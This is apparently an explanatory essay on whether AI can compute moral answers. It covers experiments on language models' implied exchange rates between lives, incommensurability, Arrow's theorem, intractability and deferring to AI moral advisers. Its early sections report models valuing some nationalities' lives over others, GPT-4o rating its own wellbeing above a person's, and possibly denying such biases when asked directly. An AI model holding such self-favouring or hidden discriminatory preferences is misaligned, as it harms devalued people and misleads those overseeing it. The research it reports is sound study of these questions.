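2. They give each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model's choices favour it. The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) ÷ √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)). Here μ is the average utility of each outcome, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.
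3. For each country, they fit a curve through the utilities for different numbers of people: utility = *a* × ln(number of people) + *b*.
4. They find the numbers of people at which two countries' curves give the same utility.

Because the curve is logarithmic, a modest gap in utility can produce a large exchange rate between lives. If *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* differs by 2.3, ten lives in one country have the same utility as one life in the other.

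GPT-4o's choices ranked lives by country in this order, from most to least valued: Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and one Nigerian life about 20. They also implied that one atheist life was worth about ten Christian lives, and that the model's own wellbeing was worth more than a middle-class American's.

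Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model might deny favouring any country if asked directly. After testing 23 models, they concluded much more broadly that language models develop value systems "in a meaningful sense". Larger models' choices fitted a single set of utilities better than smaller models' did, and the largest had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes. GPT-4o's rankings also stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions, changed the option labels or added unrelated software logs.

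If a system really used a rate like this to choose policies, the rate could matter more than the choice of curve. Suppose the thousand people who would be ruined were American and the million who would gain were Japanese. On the logarithmic curve, the policy originally failed because the loss of 1,792 exceeded the gain of 1,665. If each American counted for a tenth as much as each Japanese person, the loss would shrink to 179 and the policy would pass.

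### Is the question measuring what it seems to?

Critics doubted that the choices showed how GPT-4o valued lives. The question described the two options as "observations about the state of the world" and asked which implied state the model would prefer. A model could read this as a choice between two news reports, and news that some people have been saved may suggest other things about their country. When one critic reworded the question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. When other researchers allowed a neutral answer, GPT-4o consistently treated lives as equal regardless of nationality.

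Forcing a model to choose can make a slight leaning look like a firm preference, as in the kidney experiments without a lottery. Its forced answers are poor evidence that it would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person if it could refuse.

A researcher on the original paper has also said that the rates move much closer to one when models reason before they answer. This matters for policy because a government would presumably want the model to reason first.

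### The same choice in five different tasks

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the task a model is doing changes its choices, using over 1.2 million choices from five models. Each model either answered the bare question or made the choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. It could reason for up to a few hundred words before choosing.

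About half of the choices were between countries, on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. The rest compared 50 outcomes, including preventing a death in each of seven regions, gaining or owing money, saving animals, and stopping an AI system from being shut down.

The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed across the five tasks, with an average agreement between tasks of 0.96 on a scale where 1 means an identical order. But about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated the ratio between the utilities of pairs of outcomes in each task. For a typical pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest.

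| Model | Typical shift in exchange rates | Lowest agreement between two tasks on the order of human-life outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69 times | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.15 times | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.33 times | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 times | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 times | 0.96 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest shift in exchange rates but the most stable order for human lives. This doesn't necessarily mean that it ranked the regions the same way each time. The list included both preventing a death and adding one year of life, so consistently putting deaths first would make the order more stable. In another comparison, it ranked preventing an AI system from modifying itself above preventing a death for six of the seven regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script, and for none in the other three tasks.

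We can't use the 2.47 figure to work out how far a rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life would move, because Mazeika and colleagues turned utilities into numbers of people, while Trhlik and colleagues compared the utilities directly. The figure covers money, animals and AI as well as human lives. Because it divides the largest of five estimates by the smallest, random variation alone would push it above 1. Between any two tasks, the typical shift was 1.55 times.

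Even so, the task clearly matters. When Trhlik and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on choices between countries, changing the task made a significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons, while rewording the instructions did so in 10 per cent. The bare question that earlier researchers treated as neutral was also one of the more unusual settings. A model's answers to that question may therefore be a poor guide to what the model would choose while drafting a report for a minister.

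### What is left of the first claim

The evidence still supports the claim that models' choices form patterns. Across all five tasks, the models generally chose saving lives over receiving money, and receiving money over owing it. A model's choices can also show a leaning that its answers to direct questions would contradict, and testing thousands of choices is a good way to find it.

The evidence contradicts the claim that a model has one fixed exchange rate between lives, so any published rate needs a description of the question and the task that produced it. Trhlik and colleagues don't show that the differences between nationalities disappear, though, since a rate can vary a good deal and still always favour the same group. The results from the rewording and the neutral option are stronger evidence against GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities, because the differences shrank or vanished.

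Unstable rates are a risk to a minority. If a model's choices depend on the task, it might protect the thousand people when an official asks for a briefing but not when she asks for a speech.

### Results from newer models

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to models including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), who built it, report "clear differences" in which people, companies and countries the models favour. But the questions about countries cover whose growing influence the model would welcome and which country it trusts more to be a force for good. A model could favour or oppose a government's influence and still value its citizens' lives the same as anyone else's, so these results don't update the exchange rates. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning, apart from a brief explanation,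 and asked each question once in each order.

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) examines the compensation that models suggest for a one-hour delay in different countries, which is closer to a question of welfare. The amounts varied between models, and some models were much more sensitive than others to the wording of the question. Different amounts aren't always unfair, because wages and the cost of a delay vary by country, and the paper takes no position on which pattern is right. But a model that learned to value an hour by local wages could easily do the same when deciding whose losses matter, and would then give less weight to a poor minority.

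An informal 2025 repeat of the exchange-rate method compared how models value the lives of different groups. Grok 4 Fast valued people of different races and sexes roughly equally, while most of the other models tested valued some races much more than others. The rates are hard to take literally, because Claude Haiku 4.5's choices ranked "undocumented immigrants" first and "illegal aliens" second from last, although the two phrases describe the same people. The rates may therefore partly measure the tone of the words used for a group.

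A government could test for this before asking a model about the policy. It could describe the thousand people in several ways, swap their nationality with that of the million, and ask for the verdict as a briefing, a speech and a one-word answer. If the verdict changed, the government would have good reason not to rely on the model. If it stayed the same, the model would at least be consistent, but it might still recommend ruining the thousand every time.

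## Why can the answers not simply be computed?

In the kidney, river and policy cases, people had to choose a formula before a machine could give an answer. There are five main arguments that even a more capable machine could not work out the right formula, and some are much stronger than others.

### A calculation needs a goal

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality kept moving from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be done, without explaining the step. His point leads to an argument about machines:

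1. A calculation about what to do needs a goal, such as the greatest total welfare.
2. Facts about the world don't logically imply a goal.
3. So a machine that knew every fact would still have to get its goal from somewhere else.

In the dry district, "the town will run out of drinking water in August" doesn't imply "the town should get water before the cattle farms". That conclusion also needs a moral premise, such as "nobody should go thirsty so that someone else can grow cattle feed".

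A machine could perhaps learn its goal by studying which choices people approve of. But "most people would put the town first" is another fact about people, and it supports the town only if we ought to do what most people approve of. Most players of the Moral Machine spared executives over homeless people, so few of us would accept that principle without exceptions. Stenseke (2023) argues in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* that developers need a fairly clear score or goal before a system can learn moral behaviour. They must therefore already have part of the answer before training begins.

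A better objection is that the missing premise may be easy to find. Nearly everyone accepts that thirst matters more than cattle feed, and that view appears many times in a language model's training text. Hume's point shows that we need a moral premise, but not that the premise is doubtful or that a machine can't have it.

Even a premise that nobody disputes can be too vague to calculate with. A city that agrees to "prevent thirst" still has to decide whether to provide 25 litres a day or 50. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone can't remove this kind of vagueness, and that people have to deliberate about how a system is developed and where it will be used. A precise goal can also leave something out. A machine told only to prevent deaths from thirst might recommend moving everyone out of the district. According to the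 Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, the philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the "covering problem", meaning the difficulty of getting a system to pursue all of its designers' purposes and no others.

The argument is sound, but it rules out only an answer based purely on facts.

### Some values have no common scale

Even if everyone agreed about what matters in allocating a kidney, they would still need to weigh years of life against years of waiting, and there may be no scale that measures both. This problem is called incommensurability. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either, because a slightly better legal career still wouldn't clearly beat the musical one.

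Chang named this the small-improvement argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out its general form. Applied to the 34-year-old nurse and the retired teacher who need the same kidney, it runs like this:

1. The nurse's claim is neither stronger nor weaker than the teacher's.
2. If the kidney would give the nurse one more month of life than we thought, her claim would be slightly stronger than before.
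3. Even then, it would not be stronger than the teacher's.
4. If the two claims had been exactly equal, the extra month would have put the nurse ahead.

So neither claim is stronger, and they aren't equal. A single score can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Critics accept that we hesitate between the two patients but explain it differently. We may not know enough, or "stronger claim" may be vague, as "bald" is. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the small-improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false. Chang thinks such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, whose creativity can be compared although neither was more creative and they weren't equally creative.

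These explanations have different implications for a machine.

| Why we hesitate | Is there a winner for a machine to find? |
| --- | --- |
| We don't know enough | Yes, if it can find out what we are missing |
| "Stronger claim" is vague | Not until someone makes the phrase more precise |
| The claims are on a par | No, and someone has to commit to one patient |
| The claims can't be compared at all | No |

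Ignorance seems the least likely explanation here. We have already stipulated the medical facts, so the missing fact would have to be a moral one, such as exactly how many months of waiting are worth a year of life. Such a precise figure seems unlikely to exist. If it doesn't, no score is uniquely correct, whichever of the other explanations is right.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents can't even recognise such cases, because their developers build them to optimise. One common method multiplies each goal by a weight and adds up the results, which always produces either a winner or a tie. Another lists every option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Researchers used this second method to compare hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States, and left the final choice to policymakers. The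 list helps remove bad options, but it doesn't show which choices are hard, because it would include both a plan that saves a thousand lives and one that saves none but costs a dollar less.

As a remedy, Wang suggests using several scoring rules with slightly different weights and treating a choice as hard when the rules rank the patients differently. Suppose a patient's score is the years of life gained plus *w* times the years waited, and any *w* from 1 to 3 is reasonable. The nurse would gain 15 years and has waited one, while the teacher would gain 10 and has waited four.

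| Value of *w* | Nurse | Nurse with an extra month | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | **16** | **16.1** | 14 |
| 3 | 18 | 18.1 | **22** |

The rules still give conflicting answers with the extra month, as the small-improvement argument requires. If the nurse stood to gain more than 19 years, every weight in the range would favour her, so the choice would no longer be hard.

Somebody would still have to decide that the reasonable weights run from 1 to 3, and Wang offers the idea without testing it. But the proposal suggests that the problem is how developers design these agents, and that computers in general could do better.

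In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and involve people in them. She argues in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts our values. Wang replies that a self-driving car can't pass every hard choice to its driver in time. This objection matters much less for a population policy, which a government can debate for years.

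Chang also thinks that how two such options compare never justifies tossing a coin between them. This is plausible for someone choosing a career, who can commit herself to one. It is less convincing for a hospital choosing between two patients, because the hospital owes both fair treatment and could use a lottery to give them equal chances. Chang's claim leaves some room for a lottery, because it covers only reasons that come from comparing the options themselves.

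Hard choices can also cause trouble when they recur. A water authority might replace one irrigation plan with another that was on a par with it, and a year later replace that with a slightly worse version of the first. Each step would be defensible, but the authority would end up with a worse plan than it started with. A machine could avoid this by recording the options it had given up and never choosing anything worse than one of them.

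### Good judgement may not fit into rules

The philosopher John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that, however carefully we wrote down the rules of morality, we would meet cases where applying them mechanically was clearly wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and thinks that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even against it. Having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to give it back, but not if I find out that you stole it from a library.

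The argument against machines is that computers can't have moral judgement, because they can only follow rules and moral judgement can't be reduced to rules.

We could try to save the rules by adding exceptions. For example, a long wait strengthens a patient's claim to a kidney, unless she has turned down several good ones. But perhaps she turned them down because she was nursing her dying husband, so the exception needs its own exception. The list of exceptions may eventually end, but nobody seems to have completed one.

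The premise about computers is weaker, because a language model learns from examples, so its developers don't have to write down when waiting time counts. Stenseke connects this kind of learning with Aristotle's view that practical wisdom comes from experience.

A critic could point out that a trained model is still a rule in a sense, because it is a formula containing billions of numbers. But McDowell's and Dancy's examples involve rules short enough for a person to state and apply, so they don't show that a formula of that size couldn't capture good judgement. If a large enough formula could describe what happens in a human brain, good human judges also follow a rule in this sense.

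A system that learns from examples needs enough of them. Stenseke gives a standard result from learning theory:

examples needed = (1 ÷ error rate) × ln(number of candidate patterns ÷ chance of failure)

With a million candidate patterns, an error rate of 5 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of failure, this comes to only about 370 examples. But the result assumes that one of the candidate patterns is correct, that every example has the right label, and that future cases come from the same source as the examples. None of these assumptions is safe in ethics. People disagree about the labels, and Dancy's examples suggest that familiar patterns are most likely to fail in unusual cases.

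The argument therefore works against programs that rely on written rules, but not against learned models. A learned model would still need the skill it describes, which is to respond to what matters in each case and ignore the rest. The models that Libert and colleagues tested often changed their choices when only the wording changed, so at least some models can't do this reliably.

### Rankings may not combine

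A machine could avoid making its own judgement by combining everyone else's. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this has limits when there are at least three options and the method uses only people's rankings of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives these conditions for combining the rankings of a group:

- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
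- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works whatever rankings people have.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose preferences the group must always follow.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no method meets all of these conditions. Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle. Suppose a water board with three members considers three rules for a drought:

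| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Town councillor | Drinking water first | Equal cuts | Oldest rights first |
| Engineer | Equal cuts | Oldest rights first | Drinking water first |
| Farmer | Oldest rights first | Drinking water first | Equal cuts |

The councillor and the farmer prefer "drinking water first" to "equal cuts". The councillor and the engineer prefer "equal cuts" to "oldest rights first". But the engineer and the farmer prefer "oldest rights first" to "drinking water first". Each rule loses to another by two votes to one, so the board has no ranking.

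Not every set of options leads to such a cycle. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the preferences behind the cycle are not "single-peaked". Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If the board were choosing between 25, 50 and 100 litres of free water a day, and nobody ranked 50 last, majority voting would give a ranking.

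The Borda rule avoids cycles but breaks the independence condition. Suppose first place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and last place nothing. Three people rank drinking water first, then equal cuts, then oldest rights. Two rank equal cuts first, then oldest rights, then drinking water. Equal cuts wins by 7 points to 6. If those two people then move oldest rights to last place, drinking water wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed how they rank drinking water against equal cuts. Training a language model on people's ratings in effect uses the Borda rule, so its ranking of two policies could depend on what the raters thought of a third.

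The best objection is that Arrow's conditions leave out how much each person has at stake. If we can measure people's welfare and compare it between them, adding it up always gives a ranking without making anyone a dictator. The theorem is therefore most troublesome where values lack a common scale. The theorem also concerns only how to combine views. A machine that assessed people's reasons, rather than just counting their rankings, might still reach a good judgement, though the people it overruled could reasonably ask why its view should count for more than theirs.

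### Can negotiating machines get beyond Arrow?

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) propose that fairness can emerge when AI agents negotiate. They ran 600 debates between pairs of agents using the Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 language models. The agents had to divide intensive care beds, ventilators, medicines, surgery slots and nursing hours among eight patients. One agent had documents about an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's theory of justice. The other had either no assigned theory or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over patients with greater clinical need. After three rounds, each agent submitted a final division.

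Chaki and colleagues report that the joint result could meet standards of fairness that neither agent would have met alone. In one passage they write that deliberation "sidesteps" Arrow's theorem, but in the abstract they write, more cautiously, that it "navigates rather than resolves" the problem.

The paper's main results score the two agents' final divisions separately. One measure is the share of the worst-off patient's needs that a division meets, counting a need as met if the patient gets any amount of the resource. When an agent following Rawls faced a biased agent, its final divisions scored 0.593 on average and the biased agent's scored 0.061. The two agents were still far from agreement, so a hospital would need a way to choose between their divisions or combine them.

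If a debate changed the agents' minds until they agreed, combining their views would be easy, which is consistent with Arrow's theorem. But a debate guaranteed to turn any starting views into a group ranking would itself be a method of combining those views, so it would have to break one of Arrow's conditions.

Debate may still be useful, because an agent with a different aim can point out a patient the first agent has neglected. But debate can also make a fair proposal worse. The agent following Rawls scored 0.668 when its opponent had no assigned theory, but only 0.593 against the biased opponent.

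### Some calculations take too long

Suppose a government has a list of measures for dealing with a shortage, and the effect of each depends on which others it adopts. To be sure of finding the best package, it might have to check every combination, and each extra measure doubles the number of combinations.

| Measures on the list | Possible combinations | Time at a billion checks a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
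| 30 | 1.1 billion | About 1 second |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

If the order of the measures matters as well, putting just 20 of them in the best order would take 77 years.

Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the time needed to solve its hardest cases grows roughly this fast. Stenseke finds intractable problems in every major approach to ethics. They arise, for example, in predicting consequences, reasoning from rules, learning from examples, and acting when other people are also planning. Some are even undecidable, meaning that no program could solve every case, however long it ran. Stenseke argues that perfect moral machines are impossible because moral theories require the best action, and finding it is often intractable.

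Stenseke points out that approximating an answer is often intractable too, for example when estimating probabilities in a large network of causes. Where an approximation can be computed, it may be good enough, since a government needs a good package and not necessarily the best of 10³⁰.

But these results describe the hardest cases, and real ones are often easier. Some patients have a willing donor whose kidney isn't a match, so hospitals arrange swaps between patient-donor pairs. In 2007 David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm proved that finding the best set of swaps, with at most three pairs in each swap, belongs to a class of problems that almost certainly have no fast general solution. Their program still found the best set for simulated pools of 10,000 pairs.

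A machine could still be useful even though intractability prevents it from being perfect. A government would have to decide which errors it could accept, because a shortcut that usually finds a good package might do so by overlooking small groups of people. In *How to Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory*, Baek (2018) makes the stronger claim that goodness itself can't be computed, but only because he defines goodness as uncomputable.

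### Do people have the same limits?

Most of these arguments apply to people as well. A surgeon also needs a moral premise to decide who gets the kidney, although hers comes from her upbringing and experience rather than from a developer. An ethics committee also has no common scale for comparing years of life with years of waiting. Arrow was writing about groups of people, and his theorem applies to a parliament just as it does to a machine.

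Whether intractability limits people as it limits machines depends partly on whether brains compute. Stenseke suggests that human moral thinking must be tractable if it is a kind of computation, so a theory that requires impossible calculations is too demanding for people as well. Some people deny that brains compute. The philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that no machine could match the human mind, but most logicians are unconvinced. Even if Lucas was right, people have too little time and memory to consider 10³⁰ combinations of policies by any method.

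If brains compute, a machine could in principle do whatever a good human judge does when she weighs a case. It might do so without understanding the case or caring about the patients. That would be a serious difference, but it wouldn't make the machine's verdict wrong.

Wang describes a way of settling hard choices that may be open to people but not to machines. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Someone in that position can deliberate, come to care more about one option, and make the choice his own. An AI agent would have to change its own objectives to do the same, and Wang argues that current agents lack the autonomy to do that. We may not want them to have it, because a machine that could rewrite its goals whenever a choice was hard would be difficult to control.

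### Is there a correct answer to find?

Suppose a machine's answer is that the nurse should get the kidney. Whether that could be correct depends on what moral claims are, which is a question for metaethics. There are four well-known positions.

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Some of them think that moral facts are natural facts, such as facts about wellbeing. Hume's gap doesn't refute this view, because two things can be identical even if logic alone can't show it, as with water and H₂O. If realism is true, the machine could be right about the nurse even if everyone else disagreed. But this would be very hard to check, and agreement between several machines trained on similar text would be weak evidence that they were right. It might also be true that either patient could rightly get the kidney.

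Constructivists think that moral truths depend on a suitable procedure of reasoning or agreement. Rawls, for example, asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. A machine could try to work out the result of such a procedure, but it would have to show that it had chosen the right procedure and predicted the result correctly. If the procedure required real people to agree, simulating them wouldn't be enough.

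For a relativist, moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a culture or group. The machine's claim about the nurse might be true by one society's standards and false by another's, so it would have to say whose standards it was using. It might describe each society's standards better than any person could, but if two communities with different standards disagreed about how to share a river, there would be no further truth about who was right.

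Expressivists think that saying "the nurse should get the kidney" mainly expresses an attitude, such as approval, and doesn't describe a fact. On this view, the machine could sincerely make a moral claim only if it had attitudes of its own. Otherwise its statement would be closer to a prediction of what people approve of. But expressivists can still think some attitudes are better than others, and a machine could help us by pointing out when ours are inconsistent or based on false beliefs.

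Philosophers haven't agreed on one of these positions. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26 per cent rejected or leaned against it. A machine couldn't divide its confidence among the four positions, as it might among theories of population, because none of them ranks the patients.

### A machine could judge well without a formula

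Even if no formula settles who should get a kidney, a machine might still judge the case well, unless good judgement requires such a formula. The way people decide is evidence that it doesn't. A good ethics committee can notice what matters about two patients, give sensible reasons and reach a defensible decision without one. Similarly, Arrhenius's theorem rules out a complete ranking of populations that meets all his conditions, but someone can still judge well between two policies.

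A formula doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The UK's score for allocating donor livers always produces a ranking, but it doesn't count survival beyond five years.

Whether a particular machine judges well therefore needs testing, and a hospital could do some of the testing without knowing who should get the kidney. It could check that the machine's answers depended on relevant facts and not on wording. It could also use the small-improvement argument as a test. If the machine's answer was that neither the nurse nor the teacher had the stronger claim, the hospital could add one month to the nurse's expected life and ask again. If the machine now firmly chose the nurse, it had probably treated the case as an exact tie. If it still made no firm choice, it would pass, but the hospital couldn't be sure why, because, as Wang points out, choices alone can't distinguish incommensurability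 from uncertainty.

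## If a machine judged better than we do, should we follow it?

Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*, a 2022 essay by the ethicist Nikolaj Møller, describes Ann and Greg, a London couple in their early thirties who want to start a family but worry about the environmental damage another person would cause. They consult an app trained on ethics articles and a huge collection of moral judgements. They enter their circumstances and moral commitments, and ask whether to have a child, adopt one or have none. The app advises them to have none, which is not the answer they hoped for.

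Suppose the app gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no moral questions right, while Ann and Greg get 70. If their mistakes are unrelated to the app's, they will disagree with it on about 34 questions, and the app will be right on 27 of those, or 79 per cent. When they disagree with the app, they should therefore be less sure of it than its record suggests, but still expect it to be right more often than they are.

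A good record can also come mostly from easy questions. If 80 of the 100 were easy and the app got them all right, it could reach 90 by getting only half of the other 20 right, which is no better than tossing a coin. Whether to have a child is presumably one of the hard questions.

Whether we should follow the app also depends on which question it has answered. Møller thinks it can be reasonable to follow an adviser who is a better judge than we are of how to live up to a commitment we sincerely hold. But Ann and Greg are committed to the environment and also strongly want a child. The app might be excellent at working out what their commitment requires but poor at judging how much their wish for a child should count against it.

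### Reducing the risk of doing wrong

If Ann and Greg accepted the app's answer without seeing why it was right, they would be practising moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it. The philosopher David Enoch defends this in *Moral Deference*. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Other things being equal, we morally ought to minimise the risk that we will do wrong.
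2. On some moral questions, someone else is a more reliable judge than we are.
3. Following that judge on those questions lowers the risk.
4. So, other things being equal, we ought to follow that judge.

Enoch thinks that deferring can even be admirable. The argument is most convincing when other people would suffer from our mistake. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, mentions his example of deciding whether a war is just. An official who relied on her own weaker judgement because she wanted to think for herself would be risking other people's lives.

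In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) repeats a more ordinary example from the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter wants to avoid sexism but is bad at recognising it in less obvious cases. Jones thinks he should believe women who tell him that a man is sexist, even when he can't see why.

Enoch's argument doesn't require the better judge to be human. Robert Sparrow argued in 2021 that a machine can't be that judge. He thinks we should take moral advice only from people with moral authority, who are wise, compassionate and trustworthy. To tell whether people have these qualities, he thinks, we need to see their faces and hear their voices. Møller replies that readers often recognise wisdom and compassion in a book. He adds that a painfully shy man might judge superbly without having any authority, and that his family would still be sensible to follow his advice. The reply seems right, but Ann and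 Greg still need some other way to tell whether the app judges well.

### What a person loses by deferring

Hills thinks that someone who relies on another person's moral verdict misses out on moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, identify the reasons when given the conclusion, and do both in similar cases.

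If Ann and Greg know only that they shouldn't have a child, they can't tell whether the answer would change if they gave up flying, or what to say to a friend who is considering a second child. People have to practise answering such questions, and an adviser can't simply hand them the ability, just as nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a description.

People who don't understand why an act is right also can't do it for the right reasons. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the correct change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives the correct change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, and he does the right thing, but he doesn't do it for the reasons that make it right, such as not cheating the customer.

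Critics accept that understanding is valuable but doubt that it justifies ignoring a reliable adviser. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) argues that relying on such advice may be less than ideal without being bad, and that ignoring it wouldn't necessarily give us more understanding. Ann and Greg could accept the app's answer tonight and spend the next year working out the reasons.

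Fileva has a different objection. People often trust their own moral intuitions without being able to explain them. For example, most people feel that some ways of killing one person to save five are worse than others, but philosophers have struggled to say why. Few people think relying on these intuitions is wrong, so a lack of understanding can't fully explain why relying on someone else's judgement seems worse.

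The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hills compares moral judgement to drinking. A temperate person has one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't copy her. Similarly, people with poor moral judgement may do better to follow someone else's advice. On the other side, Robert Howell allows in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* that deferring might almost always be what we should do. He thinks it could still be second best, because reaching the same knowledge ourselves would have been better.

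Moral deference also seems worse the longer it lasts. In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen imagines learning from someone that it is wrong to hunt arctic foxes to extinction. Accepting this on trust today seems only slightly odd, but it would be disappointing to have no other reason for believing it twenty years later. Nobody would mind if we still relied on the same person for facts about where the foxes live. Knutzen concludes that there is a presumption against moral deference, which urgent circumstances can override.

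### A private choice and a triage decision

Ann and Greg aren't in a hurry. They can ask the app for its reasons, check them, talk to friends and wait a year. They can also separate the facts from the values. If the app knows far more than they do about emissions, they can take its figures on trust. Fileva calls this "impure" deference, and few people find it troubling. Ann and Greg still don't have to accept the app's view of how much those emissions should count against having a child.

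Enoch's argument still has some force here, because the damage would fall on other people. But even if the app has worked out which option would do the least harm, many people think morality allows us to give extra weight to what matters most in our own lives. If so, the option with the lowest emissions could be admirable without being required. Ann and Greg should take the app's answer as a good reason to think again. If they still can't see why it is right after a year of trying, it seems too much to ask them to give up something central to their lives for reasons they don't grasp.

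Suppose a doctor at a train crash has two badly injured patients and one helicopter. She would send the first patient, but a machine with a better record than hers of judging such cases recommends the second. She has about a minute to decide.

Suppose she would choose wrongly in 20 of 100 such decisions and the machine in 10. Following it would spare ten patients a wrong decision. She would understand less about why each decision was right, but that loss would be hers, whereas her mistakes would harm her patients. Her wish to act on her own understanding would be little comfort to a patient she left behind. She would also have a good motive for following the machine, because she wants her patients to get the better decision. If the evidence for the machine's record is good, she should follow it.

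That conclusion applies to a single decision made under pressure. A hospital whose doctors followed the machine for twenty years without asking why would be much closer to Knutzen's example of the foxes. The hospital could reduce the problem by having staff review each case afterwards, when they had time to work out whether they agreed. It is a separate question whether the hospital has the right to use such a machine on its patients.

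### Adding the machine's answer to other evidence

The doctor could set her own view aside completely and follow the machine, or she could treat its answer as strong evidence and weigh it with everything else she knows. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the first approach "AI preemptionism". The argument for it is that if the machine is right more often than she is, giving any weight to her own view will tend to move her away from the more reliable answer.

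Lange rejects this approach. AI systems don't hesitate or show doubt as people do, and many give no usable reasons, so a doctor who dropped her own reasons would have nothing left with which to notice a mistake. Lange recommends adding the machine's output to the user's own evidence. The user still defers by default, but holds back in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
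- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A person or system of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system has plausibly not considered.

For example, the doctor might have seen the second patient stop breathing after a nurse entered the data.

Without a special reason like that, the doctor's own view will often not change the decision. Suppose the machine is right 90 per cent of the time and the doctor 70 per cent, the same rates as in Ann and Greg's case. The machine would then be right 79 per cent of the time when they disagreed and about 95 per cent of the time when they agreed. The doctor should choose the machine's option either way, but a disagreement would be a good reason to check again if she had time. These figures assume that the doctor's mistakes and the machine's are unrelated. A machine that learned from human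 writing probably shares some of our errors, which would make its agreement with us less reassuring.

Refusing to follow the machine can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose the machine is right in 90 of 100 choices between two patients. If a doctor overrules it in ten of them and is right in only three, the number of right choices falls to 86. Overruling the machine helps only if she is right more than half the times she does it, so an overconfident doctor would do better to follow it every time.

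Lange's approach also takes a lot of work. Users have to keep their own skills sharp enough to spot problems, which Lange counts as an advantage because it stops those skills from fading. Someone has to keep checking that the system is accurate and give users a way to see when it isn't. Lange accepts that few current systems would easily meet these standards, though some narrow tools for reading medical images come close.

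Lange writes about expert fields such as medicine and finance, where later facts can show who was right. The approach gives much less support to following a machine on moral questions. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about whether environmental concern should stop a couple from having children, so the third reason for holding back would nearly always apply. The first reason would also apply to any moral adviser until someone had shown that it judged moral questions well.

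### Testing moral skill without an answer key

Nothing that happens later can show who should have received a donor kidney. Testers would therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, and a bad judge could pass each of the obvious tests.

| Test | What passing would show | How a bad judge could pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its answers agree with most people's | It has learned common moral views | By repeating common prejudices |
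| Its answers stay the same when only the wording changes | Its judgements are stable | By making the same mistake every time |
| Its answers stay the same when an irrelevant trait changes | It doesn't use that trait directly | By using something that goes with the trait, such as a postcode instead of race |
| It gives good reasons | It can find considerations that people accept | By writing convincing reasons for an answer it reached in some other way |
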